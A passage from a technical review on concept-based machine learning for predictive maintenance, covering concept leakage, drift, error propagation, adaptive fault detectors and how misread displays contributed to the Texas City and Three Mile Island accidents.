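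Debole and colleagues applied this to three image datasets. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, an ordinary concept bottleneck model recognised the concepts almost perfectly, but its LEAK score was 0.18. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict gender, the score was 0.41, and "bald" and "big lips" appeared to leak the most. A low score is less informative than a high one, because the classifiers are linear and can miss information that the concept values encode nonlinearly.

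Neither measure has an established threshold for how much leakage is acceptable, and neither group tested its measure on data from machine sensors. Both measures assume that the outcome is a category, so to use them for remaining useful life, an engineer would have to divide the forecast into ranges, such as more or less than 20 flights. She would also need true concept labels for the test engines.

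### The case for pure concepts

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that measuring leakage after training doesn't address its source. The concept loss requires each value to contain all the information about its concept, but allows it to contain other information too. In the worst case, a value could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss. They argue that the concept's name therefore can't fully explain the value, and that changing the value may alter other information as well.

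The invented engine shows how serious the second can be. At the end of the turbine's life, the fan value is 0.44 and the forecast is 18 flights. If an engineer inspects the fan, finds it healthy and correctly changes the value to 0, the forecast rises to 40 flights, because the fan value also held the model's only information about the turbine.

To prevent this, Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss term that penalises any part of an internal value that can't be predicted from the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the term pulls the value towards 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false, so intermediate values increase the loss.

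They tested the method on five image datasets by withholding some known properties and measuring how much the concept values reduced uncertainty about them. In one dataset, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was nevertheless 99.9 per cent accurate, and its concept values removed 28 per cent of the uncertainty about a withheld property. The strongest penalty reduced this share to zero and accuracy to 25 per cent. On photographs of birds, where the concepts were more informative, accuracy fell only from 78 to 74 per cent, but some leakage remained.

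Almudévar and colleagues say that this loss of accuracy should not be viewed negatively, because it shows that the predictions rely less on outside information. That is reasonable if the purpose is to interpret the concepts, but plant operators who need to know when a turbine will fail need the lost accuracy. Applying the strict penalty to the fan-only model would make the fan value correct but leave the forecast unable to follow turbine wear, which is roughly what happened in the Boolean model.

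### The case for controlled leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage would make concept models impractical. A set of concepts is complete if the readings x contain essentially no further information about the outcome y once the true concepts c are known (I(y; x | c) ≈ 0). Real sets are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will require. A model that uses only pure concepts must then ignore some of the evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, because users care about accuracy, the model needs another way to use that evidence.

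Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Write R for the leaked part of the model's internal numbers. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

which requires the leaked part to contain everything the readings reveal about the outcome beyond the concepts. The second, localisation, requires that the information specific to each concept sits in a separate part, the part that changes when a person corrects the concept. The leaked information then survives the correction. The fan-only fuzzy model violates this condition, because the fan value is also where the turbine information is stored.

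The proposed training method adds a loss term equal to the forecast error when every concept is set to its true value. This term directly encourages sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga proves this assuming that localisation already holds, and only hypothesises that localisation follows because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

The main test used photographs of 200 bird species and 22 of the 112 available concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed numbers, trained with the extra term, identified 73 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 48 per cent for a model without leakage. Both models recognised the concepts about equally well. The hybrid model's predictions also improved when the researcher corrected its concepts, while the predictions of a similar model trained without the extra term hardly changed.

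Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.3 of the five with the model without leakage, while two copies of the model without leakage, initialised differently, shared 4.5 with each other. This suggests that the hybrid model used the named concepts in a similar way. The comparison doesn't show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contributed together, since many small weights can add up to more than five large ones.

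One objection to leaky models is that a person can't fully reconstruct their reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that an incomplete set of pure concepts doesn't fully explain the outcome either. But a pure model's forecast, even a poor one, follows entirely from the values on the screen, whereas an engineer may get a better forecast from a leaky model and not know where it came from. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections unreliable when conditions change, and that models may exploit accidental correlations. The paper sets these safety concerns aside because they affect neural networks in general, but a plant operator still has to deal with them.

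### Unlabelled and unseen failure modes

Forest and colleagues assume that concept sets for industrial equipment will be incomplete, since complex machines have many components and nobody understands all their failure modes. The effect of omitting a failure mode from the concept set depends on whether it occurred in the training data.

The case for controlled leakage is strong when a fault occurred but has no label, as with the turbine faults in the fan-only test. The strict model gave no warning of them, and the fuzzy model gave a warning under the wrong name. The hybrid model kept the fan value at 0 and still forecast the decline.

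The hybrid design also lets an engineer separate the contribution of the named concepts from that of the unnamed numbers, because the last stage of these models is linear. Suppose a forecast of 15 flights consists of a starting value of 40, no deduction for the fan and a deduction of 25 for the unnamed numbers. She then knows that the model has detected something none of her concepts covers, and that she should look beyond the fan. In the embedding model, the same deduction would appear under "healthy fan". The hybrid model therefore seems preferable when the concept set is incomplete, provided that the display shows the unnamed share.

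Neither approach offers much protection against a failure mode that is absent from the training data. The unnamed numbers can only carry patterns that helped to forecast past failures, and a new kind of failure may produce readings that resemble none of them. The bird experiments don't test this case, because all 200 species appeared in training and only the concept labels were missing. A test of this case on N-CMAPSS would remove every engine with a turbine fault from the training data, not just the turbine labels, and check whether the unnamed share of the forecast changes when the turbine wears.

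## How a concept drifts: different changes under one name

A concept value that is correct when an operator installs the model can become wrong later. Engineers call this drift, but they use the word for changes that have little in common. The value can become wrong because a technician moves a sensor, a supplier switches to another steel, or a data scientist retrains the model, and each case needs a different repair.

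### Five changes on one machine

In the temperature example, hourly readings of 85, 95, 100 and 88 °C against a limit of 90 °C give an exposure of 15 degree-hours, and each degree-hour adds 0.01 to the bearing's wear. Suppose the model gets all of this right at first. The table gives an invented case for each way it can then go wrong.

| What changes | Example | True value | Model's value |
|---|---|---|---|
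| The readings | A technician moves the sensor, which now reads 5 °C lower | Exposure of 15 | 5 |
| The relation between readings and wear | The plant fits a bearing whose material wears half as fast | Wear of 0.075 | 0.15 |
| The state that the model carries forward | The model adds 4 degree-hours per hour instead of 5, for 30 hours at 95 °C | Exposure of 150 | 120 |
| The definition | The plant lowers the limit to 85 °C | Exposure of 28 | 15 |
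| The meaning of the state after retraining | The "exposure" entry now rises by 5 for every running hour, and the machine runs for ten hours at 80 °C | Exposure rises by 0 | Rises by 50 |

A new duty cycle also changes the readings, but it does less harm than a moved sensor. If the machine takes on heavier work and runs at 110 °C, a program that adds up the degrees above 90 °C still gives the right exposure. De Felice and colleagues claim that models built on stable concepts are more robust to such shifts, which is true of a fixed formula. But a neural network that estimates exposure may be wrong at 110 °C if its training data stopped at 100 °C. After the technician moves the sensor, the program also gives the wrong exposure, because a reading of 90 °C now comes from a part at 95 °C.

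When the bearing material changes, the exposure shown on the screen stays correct. An engineer who checks it against the temperature log finds nothing wrong, but the wear forecast is twice as high as it should be.

Definitions are partly a matter of choice. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) uses two cutting-tool datasets that had no wear classes. The paper defines the classes from measured flank wear, and they don't correspond to the ISO criterion for tool life. A plant that switched between these classes and the ISO criterion might have to reclassify tools that hadn't changed.

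In the retraining case, suppose the new training data come from months in which the machine always ran at 95 °C. Every running hour added five degree-hours, so the exposure always equaled five times the running hours, and either one would fit the data equally well. They differ only when the machine runs cool. A change of this kind doesn't require new data. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained a network on the same engines from another random start, its attribution rankings changed considerably, though that network had no named concepts.

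### What the statistical definition covers

In machine learning, the "concept" in "concept drift" is the relation between inputs and outcome that a model has to learn, not a named physical quantity. Write x for the readings and y for the outcome. Drift has occurred between two times if

P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y)

Because P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), drift can change how often each reading x occurs, what a given reading implies about the outcome y, or both. *OML-AD* (2024), following earlier surveys, uses "real drift" for a change in P(y | x) and "virtual drift" or "data drift" for a change in P(x) alone. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) uses "concept drift" only for changes in P(y | x), while *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also uses it for changes in the readings. "Data drift" is a less confusing name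 for both kinds because it leaves "concept" free for quantities such as exposure.

On the example machine, a new duty cycle changes P(x), a new bearing material changes P(y | x), and a moved sensor changes both. The definition doesn't cover a model that undercounts exposure, or one whose exposure entry has come to mean running hours, because neither problem changes the readings or the failures.

Whether a new temperature limit counts as concept drift depends on the choice of y. If y is a label such as "exposure above 20", the same readings now get a different label, so P(y | x) has changed. If y is machine failure, P(y | x) has not changed, because editing a limit doesn't affect when the bearing fails. A detector that monitors only readings and failures can therefore raise no alarm when the displayed exposure becomes wrong for any of these three reasons.

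Researchers also classify data drift by its pace. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* lists abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring changes. Moving a sensor causes an abrupt change, and summer heat causes a recurring one. A change is usually called gradual if old and new conditions alternate until the new ones take over, and incremental if the data pass through many intermediate states, as they mostly do when equipment wears.

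Real and virtual drift are hard to tell apart in practice. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a detector for changes in P(y | x) that tracks the gradient of the model's loss, meaning the direction in which further training would push the model. If the model were exactly right, new operating conditions alone would not change the average gradient. But a real model is often inaccurate outside the conditions it was trained on, so its gradient may shift even when the physics stays the same. On the example machine, a network that underestimates exposure at 110 °C could trigger such a detector, falsely indicating that the bearing now wears differently.

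### Does alignment decay exponentially?

De Felice and colleagues claim that alignment could decay exponentially if designers drop the condition on a concept's next value. They don't derive this claim or specify which quantity would decay, but a simple calculation shows when it would be true.

Let eₜ be the model's value minus the true value at step t. Suppose each propagation step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error b:

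eₜ₊₁ = a · eₜ + b

Starting from no error, the error after n steps is

eₙ = b · (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

This equals n·b if a is 1, and b·(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a) otherwise. In all three invented cases below, b is −1.

| a | Case | True value after 30 steps | Model's value after 30 steps | Error after 10 steps | After 30 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A cool machine keeps an exposure of 10, but the model removes 10% per step | 10 | 0.4 | −6.5 | −9.6 | −10.0 |
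| 1 | A machine at 95 °C adds 5 degree-hours per step, but the model adds 4 | 150 | 120 | −10 | −30 | −60 |
| 1.05 | Wear grows by 5% per step from 20, but the model also subtracts 1 each time | 86 | 20 | −12.6 | −66 | −354 |

Only the error with a = 1.05 grows exponentially. A running total has a = 1, because its next value is its present value plus the new heat, so any error carries over unchanged. A constant undercount therefore makes the error grow linearly for the accumulated exposure in De Felice and colleagues' example. Exponential growth requires a quantity that grows faster as it gets larger, as when a worn bearing runs hotter and the extra heat wears it faster. In that case the model's small undercount exactly cancels the growth, and its forecast stays at 20 while the true wear more than quadruples.

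A bounded error can still be harmful. With a = 0.9 the error never exceeds 10, but the true exposure is also 10, so after 30 steps the model has lost 96 per cent of it. The model's record of past heat shrinks exponentially, because it is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. This is perhaps the most natural reading of the claim for a latent state that an ordinary recurrent network carries forward.

The claim also holds for yes-or-no concepts under the strict definition, which allows no error. If a correct value has a 0.99 probability of staying correct at each step, independently of the other steps, and a wrong value never recovers, the chance that the value is still correct is 74 per cent after 30 steps and under 1 per cent after 480. Those assumptions are strong, so "could decay exponentially" is defensible as a possibility but not as a general law. It also suggests the wrong shape for a numerical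 running total.

A designer has some control over a, which is exactly 1 if the amount the model adds each hour depends only on the temperature and not on the exposure so far. Regular re-estimation also limits how long propagation errors accumulate. In De Felice and colleagues' sketch, where re-estimation happens every hour, they accumulate only over the length of the forecast, rather than over the life of the machine as they would in a model that carried its state for that long.

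In the recursion, correcting a concept once sets its current error to zero but leaves b unchanged, so ten steps later the three errors are back at −6.5, −10 and −12.6. This limits De Felice and colleagues' suggestion that a person could correct a concept once and thereby update all its future values, without intervening at every step. A lasting repair has to change the propagation step, which they also propose.

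There is little evidence on how a and b behave in real monitoring models. *Local-Global Feature Mixer and Trend-Guided Consistent Learning for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) describes a network that extends a health index towards the failure threshold by feeding its own predictions back in. According to the paper, most competing models are trained on the error at each separate point, which doesn't control the forecast's direction. The researchers added a loss for the trend, and in two published examples the index kept heading towards the threshold over long forecasts, despite fluctuations. Their model had the lowest error when the forecast began late in the equipment's life, but some competitors predicted the remaining life better from an earlier start. A correct trend also doesn't guarantee alignment, because an index can move in the right direction at the wrong speed.

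*Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026), which studies a fleet of production machines, notes that errors over long horizons may diverge across several successive steps. The standard measure of this divergence is the Lyapunov exponent, which for the recursion above is the logarithm of a. According to the paper, estimating the exponent requires long, stationary records, which an operating plant doesn't have.

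### Why wear looks like data drift

A drift detector compares recent readings with older ones. Wear changes the readings, which is why condition monitoring works. *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach* (2024) lists signal features that reveal a worn cutting tool. The mean is stable in an undisturbed process but shifts with wear, which also raises the signal energy and can move the dominant frequency. A detector with no information about milling would report each of these changes as data drift.

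If the average temperature of the example machine rises by 5 °C, the cause could be a hot summer, a heavier duty cycle or a failing bearing, and the average looks the same in each case. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) observes that load, environment, control strategy and progressive degradation all shift industrial data substantially, even without a fault. Because failures are rare, most fault detectors learn only what healthy operation looks like, so they have no examples for telling these causes apart. Models trained on run-to-failure records do have examples of wear.

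Researchers have interpreted drift in opposite ways. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* lists ageing equipment, changed process settings and deteriorating sensors as causes of drift, to which the model may have to adapt. *Machine Learning Based Concept Drift Detection for Predictive Maintenance* treats drift as a possible sign that the machine is defective. Either interpretation can be correct, but engineers would replace the model under the first and repair the machine under the second.

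### Drift in the cooling of ship motors

The best field evidence comes from Tveten and Stakkeland (2024), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*. They collected a combined 162 years of measurements from 45 electric propulsion motors on 15 ships. For each motor, a model predicts the winding temperatures from power, speed, torque and cooling conditions. The residual, which is the measured temperature minus the predicted one, should stay near zero. If it stays large and positive for long enough, it triggers an overheating alarm.

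On several ships, the residuals shifted suddenly. In the published example, their average fell from 0 to about −7. The researchers traced the shift to maintenance work that had modified the motors' cooling. The motors were healthy, but the same power and speed now led to a lower temperature, which is a change in P(y | x).

A fall of this kind can hide a fault, since an overheating motor has to run 7 degrees hotter before its residual turns positive. Tveten and Stakkeland call this "blinding". A rise would cause false alarms. Tveten and Stakkeland repair the detector without retraining the model by subtracting a moving estimate of the average residual. They delay this estimate so that the most recent hours, which might contain a fault, don't affect it.

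The researchers then tested the detector by adding about a thousand simulated faults to the real data. In each fault, a hot spot warms to 145 °C at 0.62 °C per minute, a rate taken from one real incident. All the real drifts lowered the temperature, so they reversed the sign of the drifts to simulate rises.

| Baseline after the drift | Method | False alarms | Faults found | Median warning before failure |
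|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (simulated) | No adaptation | 189 | 93.6% | 49 min |
| Higher (simulated) | Moving estimate | 4 | 89.5% | 42 min |
| No drift | No adaptation | 13 | 93.3% | 49 min |
| No drift | Moving estimate | 4 | 94.2% | 49 min |
| Lower (real) | No adaptation | 4 | 93.1% | 48 min |
| Lower (real) | Moving estimate | 4 | 97.0% | 56 min |

With the real drifts, adaptation more than halved the share of missed faults and gave eight more minutes of warning. With the simulated rises, it removed nearly all the false alarms, but the detector also found fewer faults. This is probably because the uncorrected residuals were already close to the alarm threshold, which made both false and true alarms more frequent.

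A fixed alarm at 130 °C detected every simulated fault in all three scenarios, with at most one false alarm. It gave a median warning of only 15 minutes, and Tveten and Stakkeland say nobody could have set the limit so low without detailed knowledge of the motors' history. Still, a fixed limit on a measured temperature doesn't change when a model adapts, and they suggest running it alongside the model.

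Another advantage of correcting a single offset instead of retraining is that the rest of the model stays the same, so its other variables keep whatever meaning they had. However, an offset can correct only a constant shift. If the new cooling had helped mainly at full power, a single offset would have been too high at some loads and too low at others.

### When adaptation absorbs a fault

Tveten and Stakkeland's method treats a change as a fault if it develops within a few hours, and as drift only if it lasts for more than a day. This suits a motor winding, which at 0.62 °C per minute heats from 60 to 145 °C in a little over two hours. But if a bearing wears out over months, the same rule classifies the wear as drift.

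Suppose friction in a worn bearing raises its temperature by 0.1 °C per day, and the alarm sounds when the residual reaches 5 °C. Without adaptation, that happens on day 50. If the detector instead subtracts the average residual from 2 to 12 days ago, that average is centered 7 days back and trails the current residual by 0.7 °C. The adapted residual then stays at 0.7 °C for as long as the bearing warms at this rate. On day 90 the bearing is 9 °C hotter than a healthy one, and the alarm still hasn't sounded. A longer delay would raise the adapted residual, but only in proportion to the delay, so reaching the threshold would require an average centered 50 days back. The detector would then take weeks to adapt to new cooling.

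Tveten and Stakkeland call the masking of a fault the worst case for an adaptive algorithm, and they mention limiting the size of the correction as an easy extension. In the bearing example, a limit of 3 °C would let the alarm sound on day 80, but it would also leave 4 of the 7 degrees from a real cooling change uncorrected.

Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, measured how adaptation affects fault detection on data from two test facilities that pump air and liquids through pipes. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce healthy readings but reproduces unusual ones badly. One of the adaptation methods they compared, adaptive batch normalisation, rescales the network's internal values by the mean and spread of each incoming batch. If the whole batch comes from a leaking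 system, the leak shifts the mean, and the rescaling removes some of the evidence of the leak.

The researchers' own method divides the inputs into settings that operators control, such as the flow of air and water into the system, and sensor measurements, such as downstream pressure. The autoencoder stays fixed, and a small extra network adapts to the settings alone. The table gives F1 scores for one of the facilities.

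| Fault | No adaptation | Batch normalisation | Adapting to settings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air leak | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Air blockage | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

For the gradual air leak, adaptation made the detector much worse. Overall accuracy was 81 per cent with and without adaptation, so a plant that tracked only that figure wouldn't have noticed. For the diverted flow, the same adaptation was a large improvement. Across all nine faults at both facilities, batch normalisation raised the F1 score for five, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Automatic adaptation can therefore absorb a fault, but it usually doesn't, at least for faults that someone introduces by turning a valve over minutes or hours.

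Separating settings from measurements makes sense because a worn part doesn't change what the operator asked for. The separation is imperfect in these data because the measured air flow into the system counts as a setting, and a leak or blockage in the air supply could alter it. Some of the gains may come from a better-placed alarm threshold. For a blocked air line at the other facility, the F1 score rose from 0.43 to 0.70, but a measure of how well the scores separate faulty from healthy data across all thresholds stayed at 0.61.

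Other methods limit adaptation in different ways. *CANDI* (2026) updates an anomaly detector only on selected samples and preserves what the detector learned in training, which helps if the selection leaves out the first signs of a fault. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends that a system suspend its anomaly decisions when the operating regime changes, retrain on the new normal conditions and then resume. If the system mistakes a failing bearing for a new regime, it turns off the alarm when the plant needs it and retrains on faulty data. The paper also suggests triggering retraining from recorded changes in process parameters, which is safer because a failing bearing doesn't change the settings in the control system.

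### A failing bearing among new products

Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, studied a steel mill that rolls strip to different thicknesses. Every new product changes the forces, torques and motor currents, and so does a failing bearing. They used 10,000 samples from a simulator built on measurements from a real plant. The first 8,000 come from the main product. Four blocks of 500 follow, covering in turn a second product, the same product with a bearing failure on the second of four rolling stands, and two further products.

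Four standard anomaly detectors, trained on the main product, tended to flag the new products as well as the failure. The researchers' change detector placed the four transitions at samples 8,010, 8,550, 9,042 and 9,515, 10 to 50 samples late, but it couldn't identify which of them was the failure. An adaptive model that treats every transition as a new product would have adapted to the broken bearing.

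The researchers propose letting the model adapt and tracking how its reliance on each signal changes. After each transition, they retrain it in batches of 50 samples and calculate SHAP values for each signal. During the failure, the values for current and torque on the second stand moved clearly away from their level during the product changes. An expert from the plant had named these signals as the important ones for bearing wear and confirmed the results. An automatic test also flagged changes in torque on the third and fourth stands, which the researchers regard as probable false alarms. A person therefore still has to judge whether a change indicates a failure, and the experiment can't show how often that judgement would be right because it contains only one simulated failure.

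A simpler check would have worked on this stream. The data include the strip's thickness and width, which change at samples 8,000, 9,000 and 9,500 but not at 8,500, where the bearing fails. A planner with the order book could have seen that no new product explained the transition at 8,500. A maintenance job caused the change in the ships' cooling, and someone could have looked that up too.

Records of this kind can explain a sudden change but are less useful for slow wear, which has no date to look up. Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues describe gradual shifts as a limitation of their method and one of the hardest problems in streaming data. Tveten and Stakkeland also restrict their method to sudden shifts, because all the drifts they found in the motors were sudden.

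## Which wrong decisions can follow

A wrong concept value causes harm through the decisions people base on it. An engineer who trusts the value may wait too long to act, stop a healthy machine or repair the wrong part, depending on how the value differs from the equipment's actual condition.

### A sensor that reads two degrees low

Suppose a machine with a limit of 90 °C runs at 95 °C all day, and the plant replaces its bearing when the accumulated heat exposure reaches 3,600 degree-hours. The bearing gains 5 × 24 = 120 degree-hours a day, so its replacement is due on day 30. But the temperature sensor reads 2 °C low from the first day, so the model receives 93 °C and adds only 3 × 24 = 72 degree-hours a day.

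| Day | True exposure | Displayed exposure | Displayed share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 720 | 20% |
| 30 | 3,600 | 2,160 | 60% |
| 40 | 4,800 | 2,880 | 80% |
| 50 | 6,000 | 3,600 | 100% |

On day 30 the engineer sees 60 per cent. She divides the remaining 1,440 degree-hours by 72 and concludes that the bearing has 20 days left, but under the plant's rule it has none. The outcome depends on the safety margin in the limit. If such bearings fail at about 7,200 degree-hours, she replaces this one in time on day 50 and never learns of the error. If they fail at 5,400, the bearing fails on day 45, while the screen shows 90 per cent.

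An error of 2 degrees is about 2 per cent of the temperature, but it removes 40 per cent of the exposure, because only the degrees above the temperature limit count. If the part runs m degrees above that limit and the sensor reads b degrees low, the display shows (m − b)/m of the true exposure, as long as b is smaller than m. At 100 °C the same sensor would delay the replacement only from day 15 to day 19. At 92 °C the displayed exposure would stay at zero, although the bearing would reach its exposure limit on day 75. The delay is also shorter if the error begins later. In the original example, if the sensor had read correctly until day 20, the display would have reached the exposure limit on day 37.

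Comparing the exposure with the temperature log doesn't help the engineer here, because the log contains the same 93 °C readings, which add up to exactly 2,160 degree-hours by day 30. The model's arithmetic is correct, so she won't find the problem until she questions the sensor.

### What the engineer concludes and does

A concept can mislead her in ways other than a low reading. The table lists them, with the decision each makes likely.

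| Mismatch | What she concludes | What she does | What she risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value is too low | The part has life left | Postpones the replacement | The part fails in service |
| The value is too high | The part is nearly worn out | Stops the machine early | Lost production and a wasted part |
| The value names the wrong component | That component is failing | Repairs it | The failing component stays in service |
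| The forecast is right for the wrong reason | The named cause explains the date | Treats the named cause | The real cause continues |
| The value ignores a repair | The new part is as worn as the old one | Replaces it again, or stops trusting the display | A wasted part, or a true warning that she ignores later |

Researchers usually treat late warnings as worse than early ones. Forest and colleagues score their turbofan forecasts with a NASA formula, which gives a penalty of exp(e/10) − 1 to a forecast that is e flights too long and exp(e/13) − 1 to one that is e flights too short. For an error of 20 flights, the penalty is 6.4 if the warning is late and 3.7 if it is early, a ratio of about 1.7. A plant would have to set its own ratio, and 1.7 is far too small if the failure of a cheap bearing can wreck an expensive compressor.

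Shutting down early can also do harm. If the sensor in the example read 2 °C high instead of low, the display would reach the limit after about 21 days, with 29 per cent of the bearing's permitted exposure unused. A machine running at 89 °C, which accumulates no exposure, would appear to reach the limit after 150 days. Stopping it would lose production, and restarting it could be dangerous. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), on an accident at BP's Texas City refinery, the previous owner analysed 15 years of operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than during normal running. That figure applies to refinery units and probably not to a single motor, but it is a reason not to follow the rule "if in doubt, shut down" wherever startups are hazardous.

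When a model names the wrong component and the crew finds it healthy, the error is an inconvenience, because the crew can see the mistake and look elsewhere. Finding real damage there may be worse. With combined turbine faults, the models of Forest and colleagues usually flagged only one of the two turbines. A crew that opened that turbine would find it worn, repair it and have no obvious reason to open the other.

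A correct forecast with a wrong explanation is hard to notice because the model passes every test of its predicted date. The error matters only when an engineer acts on the explanation. Suppose a bearing is short of lubricant, which also makes it run hot, and the model correctly forecasts failure in 20 days but bases this on heat exposure. The engineer adds cooling. The temperature falls below 90 °C, the exposure stops rising and the model forecasts a later failure, but the bearing still lacks lubricant and may fail close to the original date.

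Mistakes in tracking repairs can make equipment look worse or better than it is. Under the correction rule of Forest and colleagues, a confirmed fault stays set at 1. Once a workshop has replaced the component, someone has to remove that setting, or the model will keep forecasting as if the engine still had the fault. The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the exposure returns to zero whenever a work order records a new bearing, and someone closes the order on day 30 without fitting one. Even with an accurate sensor, the display then reaches the limit on day 60, when the old bearing has accumulated 7,200 degree-hours.

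At Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board learned that maintenance staff could close a job order before completing the work. The plant had several closed orders for one faulty alarm, but workers said nobody had finished the repair, and one order showed no labour or materials.

### Why a name can make an error worse

Naming an entry in a model's latent state lets one error affect several decisions. An engineer can't do much with a value of 0.6 in entry 17, so if it is wrong, the error reaches her only through the forecast. When the screen shows "heat exposure: 60 per cent", she can use the number for decisions that the model's designers never considered. She might run the machine hotter for a week because 40 per cent of the limit seems to remain, or ask for the new bearing to arrive on day 45. If a technician reports a rough noise on day 35, she may discount this evidence that the reading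 is wrong and look for another cause, because the display shows only 70 per cent.

In a hypothetical temperature example, De Felice and colleagues warn that if the propagation step fails to preserve the meaning of the exposure, the next state could represent an unrelated concept, "potentially leading to critical misinterpretations". They see their assumption that a concept keeps its meaning as an advantage, because people can then correct a deployed model reliably. But plant staff still have to keep the sensor and the work orders accurate, and an engineer who takes the assumption for a guarantee has less reason to check them.

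However, a name also makes an error easier to find, because anyone with a second thermometer can show that 93 °C is wrong, and therefore that 60 per cent is wrong. A named concept is the better choice if people check it, but may be worse if they skip the check because the name looks sensible.

Forest and colleagues caution that explaining a model's prediction is not guaranteed to improve a person's decision. In experiments by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps helped factory workers overrule the model's wrong predictions but made radiologists slightly less likely to do so. One possible reason is that a worker can see directly whether a circuit board has a defect, while a radiologist often has to judge an ambiguous shadow. An operator monitoring a bearing inside a closed housing can't see a fault directly, so their task is closer to the radiologist's.

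These experiments used heatmaps on images, so they can't show how strongly a wrong value for "heat exposure" would influence a maintenance engineer. Researchers could test this directly by giving engineers the same wrong forecast, also showing half of them a wrong but plausible exposure value, and counting how many in each group postpone the repair.

### The level transmitter at Texas City

People misread named quantities long before neural networks estimated them. In two major accidents, official investigators worked out what a display had measured and what the operators thought it meant.

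On 23 March 2005, an explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. A crew restarting a 170-foot (52 m) distillation tower had pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed into the relief system and shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire.

The tower had a level transmitter that covered a five-foot span near the bottom. It measured the buoyancy of a displacer, a body that hung in the liquid. While the surface of the liquid was somewhere along the displacer, the buoyancy rose with the level, and so did the reading. Once the liquid covered the displacer completely, the buoyancy depended only on the liquid's density, which fell as a furnace heated the liquid. From then on the reading measured density, although the screen still showed it as a level.

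The figures from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board fit this explanation closely. In its tests, a fully covered transmitter would read 100 per cent in a liquid with a relative density of 0.705. At the temperature at the base of the tower, the liquid's relative density was about 0.55, so a fully covered transmitter would read about 78 per cent (0.55 ÷ 0.705). The screen showed 78 per cent shortly before the tower overflowed.

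| Time on 23 March | Displayed reading | Height the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The investigators later calculated the actual levels and concluded that nobody had calibrated the transmitter for this liquid at its operating temperature. The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process, and the technicians who did the calibrations said they had no access to the data sheets. With the right calibration, the reading would have stayed at the top of its range, but it would not have shown how far above that range the liquid had risen.

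The operator at the control board believed the falling level reading because, in his experience, the level fell as the tower heated up. A separate high-level alarm, jammed by worn parts, stayed silent, and he took that as confirmation. Another alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., but it was of little use as a warning because operators routinely filled the tower past its set point during startups. When the pressure rose at 12:41 p.m., the crew blamed overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier startups.

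The control system displayed evidence that the level reading was wrong. It showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, when in fact almost nothing was leaving. But the two flows appeared on different screens, and the system didn't calculate the balance between them.

The Safety Board attributes the disaster to organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of BP, not to the transmitter alone. The operator had kept the outlet valve closed, contrary to the written procedure, after a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full. He was responsible for three units at once. An experienced supervisor had left for a family emergency, and no qualified person replaced him. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably tired. BP had placed the trailers in which people died close to the vent stack. Managers had allowed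 the startup although staff had already reported that the transmitter was faulty.

Of these causes, the transmitter most closely resembles a concept that stops matching the equipment. It measured level adequately within a limited range but measured something else outside it, and the screen didn't show the change. A neural network that estimates exposure could fail in a similar way when a machine runs hotter than any in the network's training data.

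### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the display had never measured what the operators thought it did. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened as designed when the pressure rose too high, then stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) investigated why the operators failed to notice for more than two hours, while the reactor lost cooling water.

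A light in the control room showed that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, so they paid too little attention to other indications that water was escaping. According to the President's Commission, the valve had also stuck open a year earlier, and the plant had installed the light in response.

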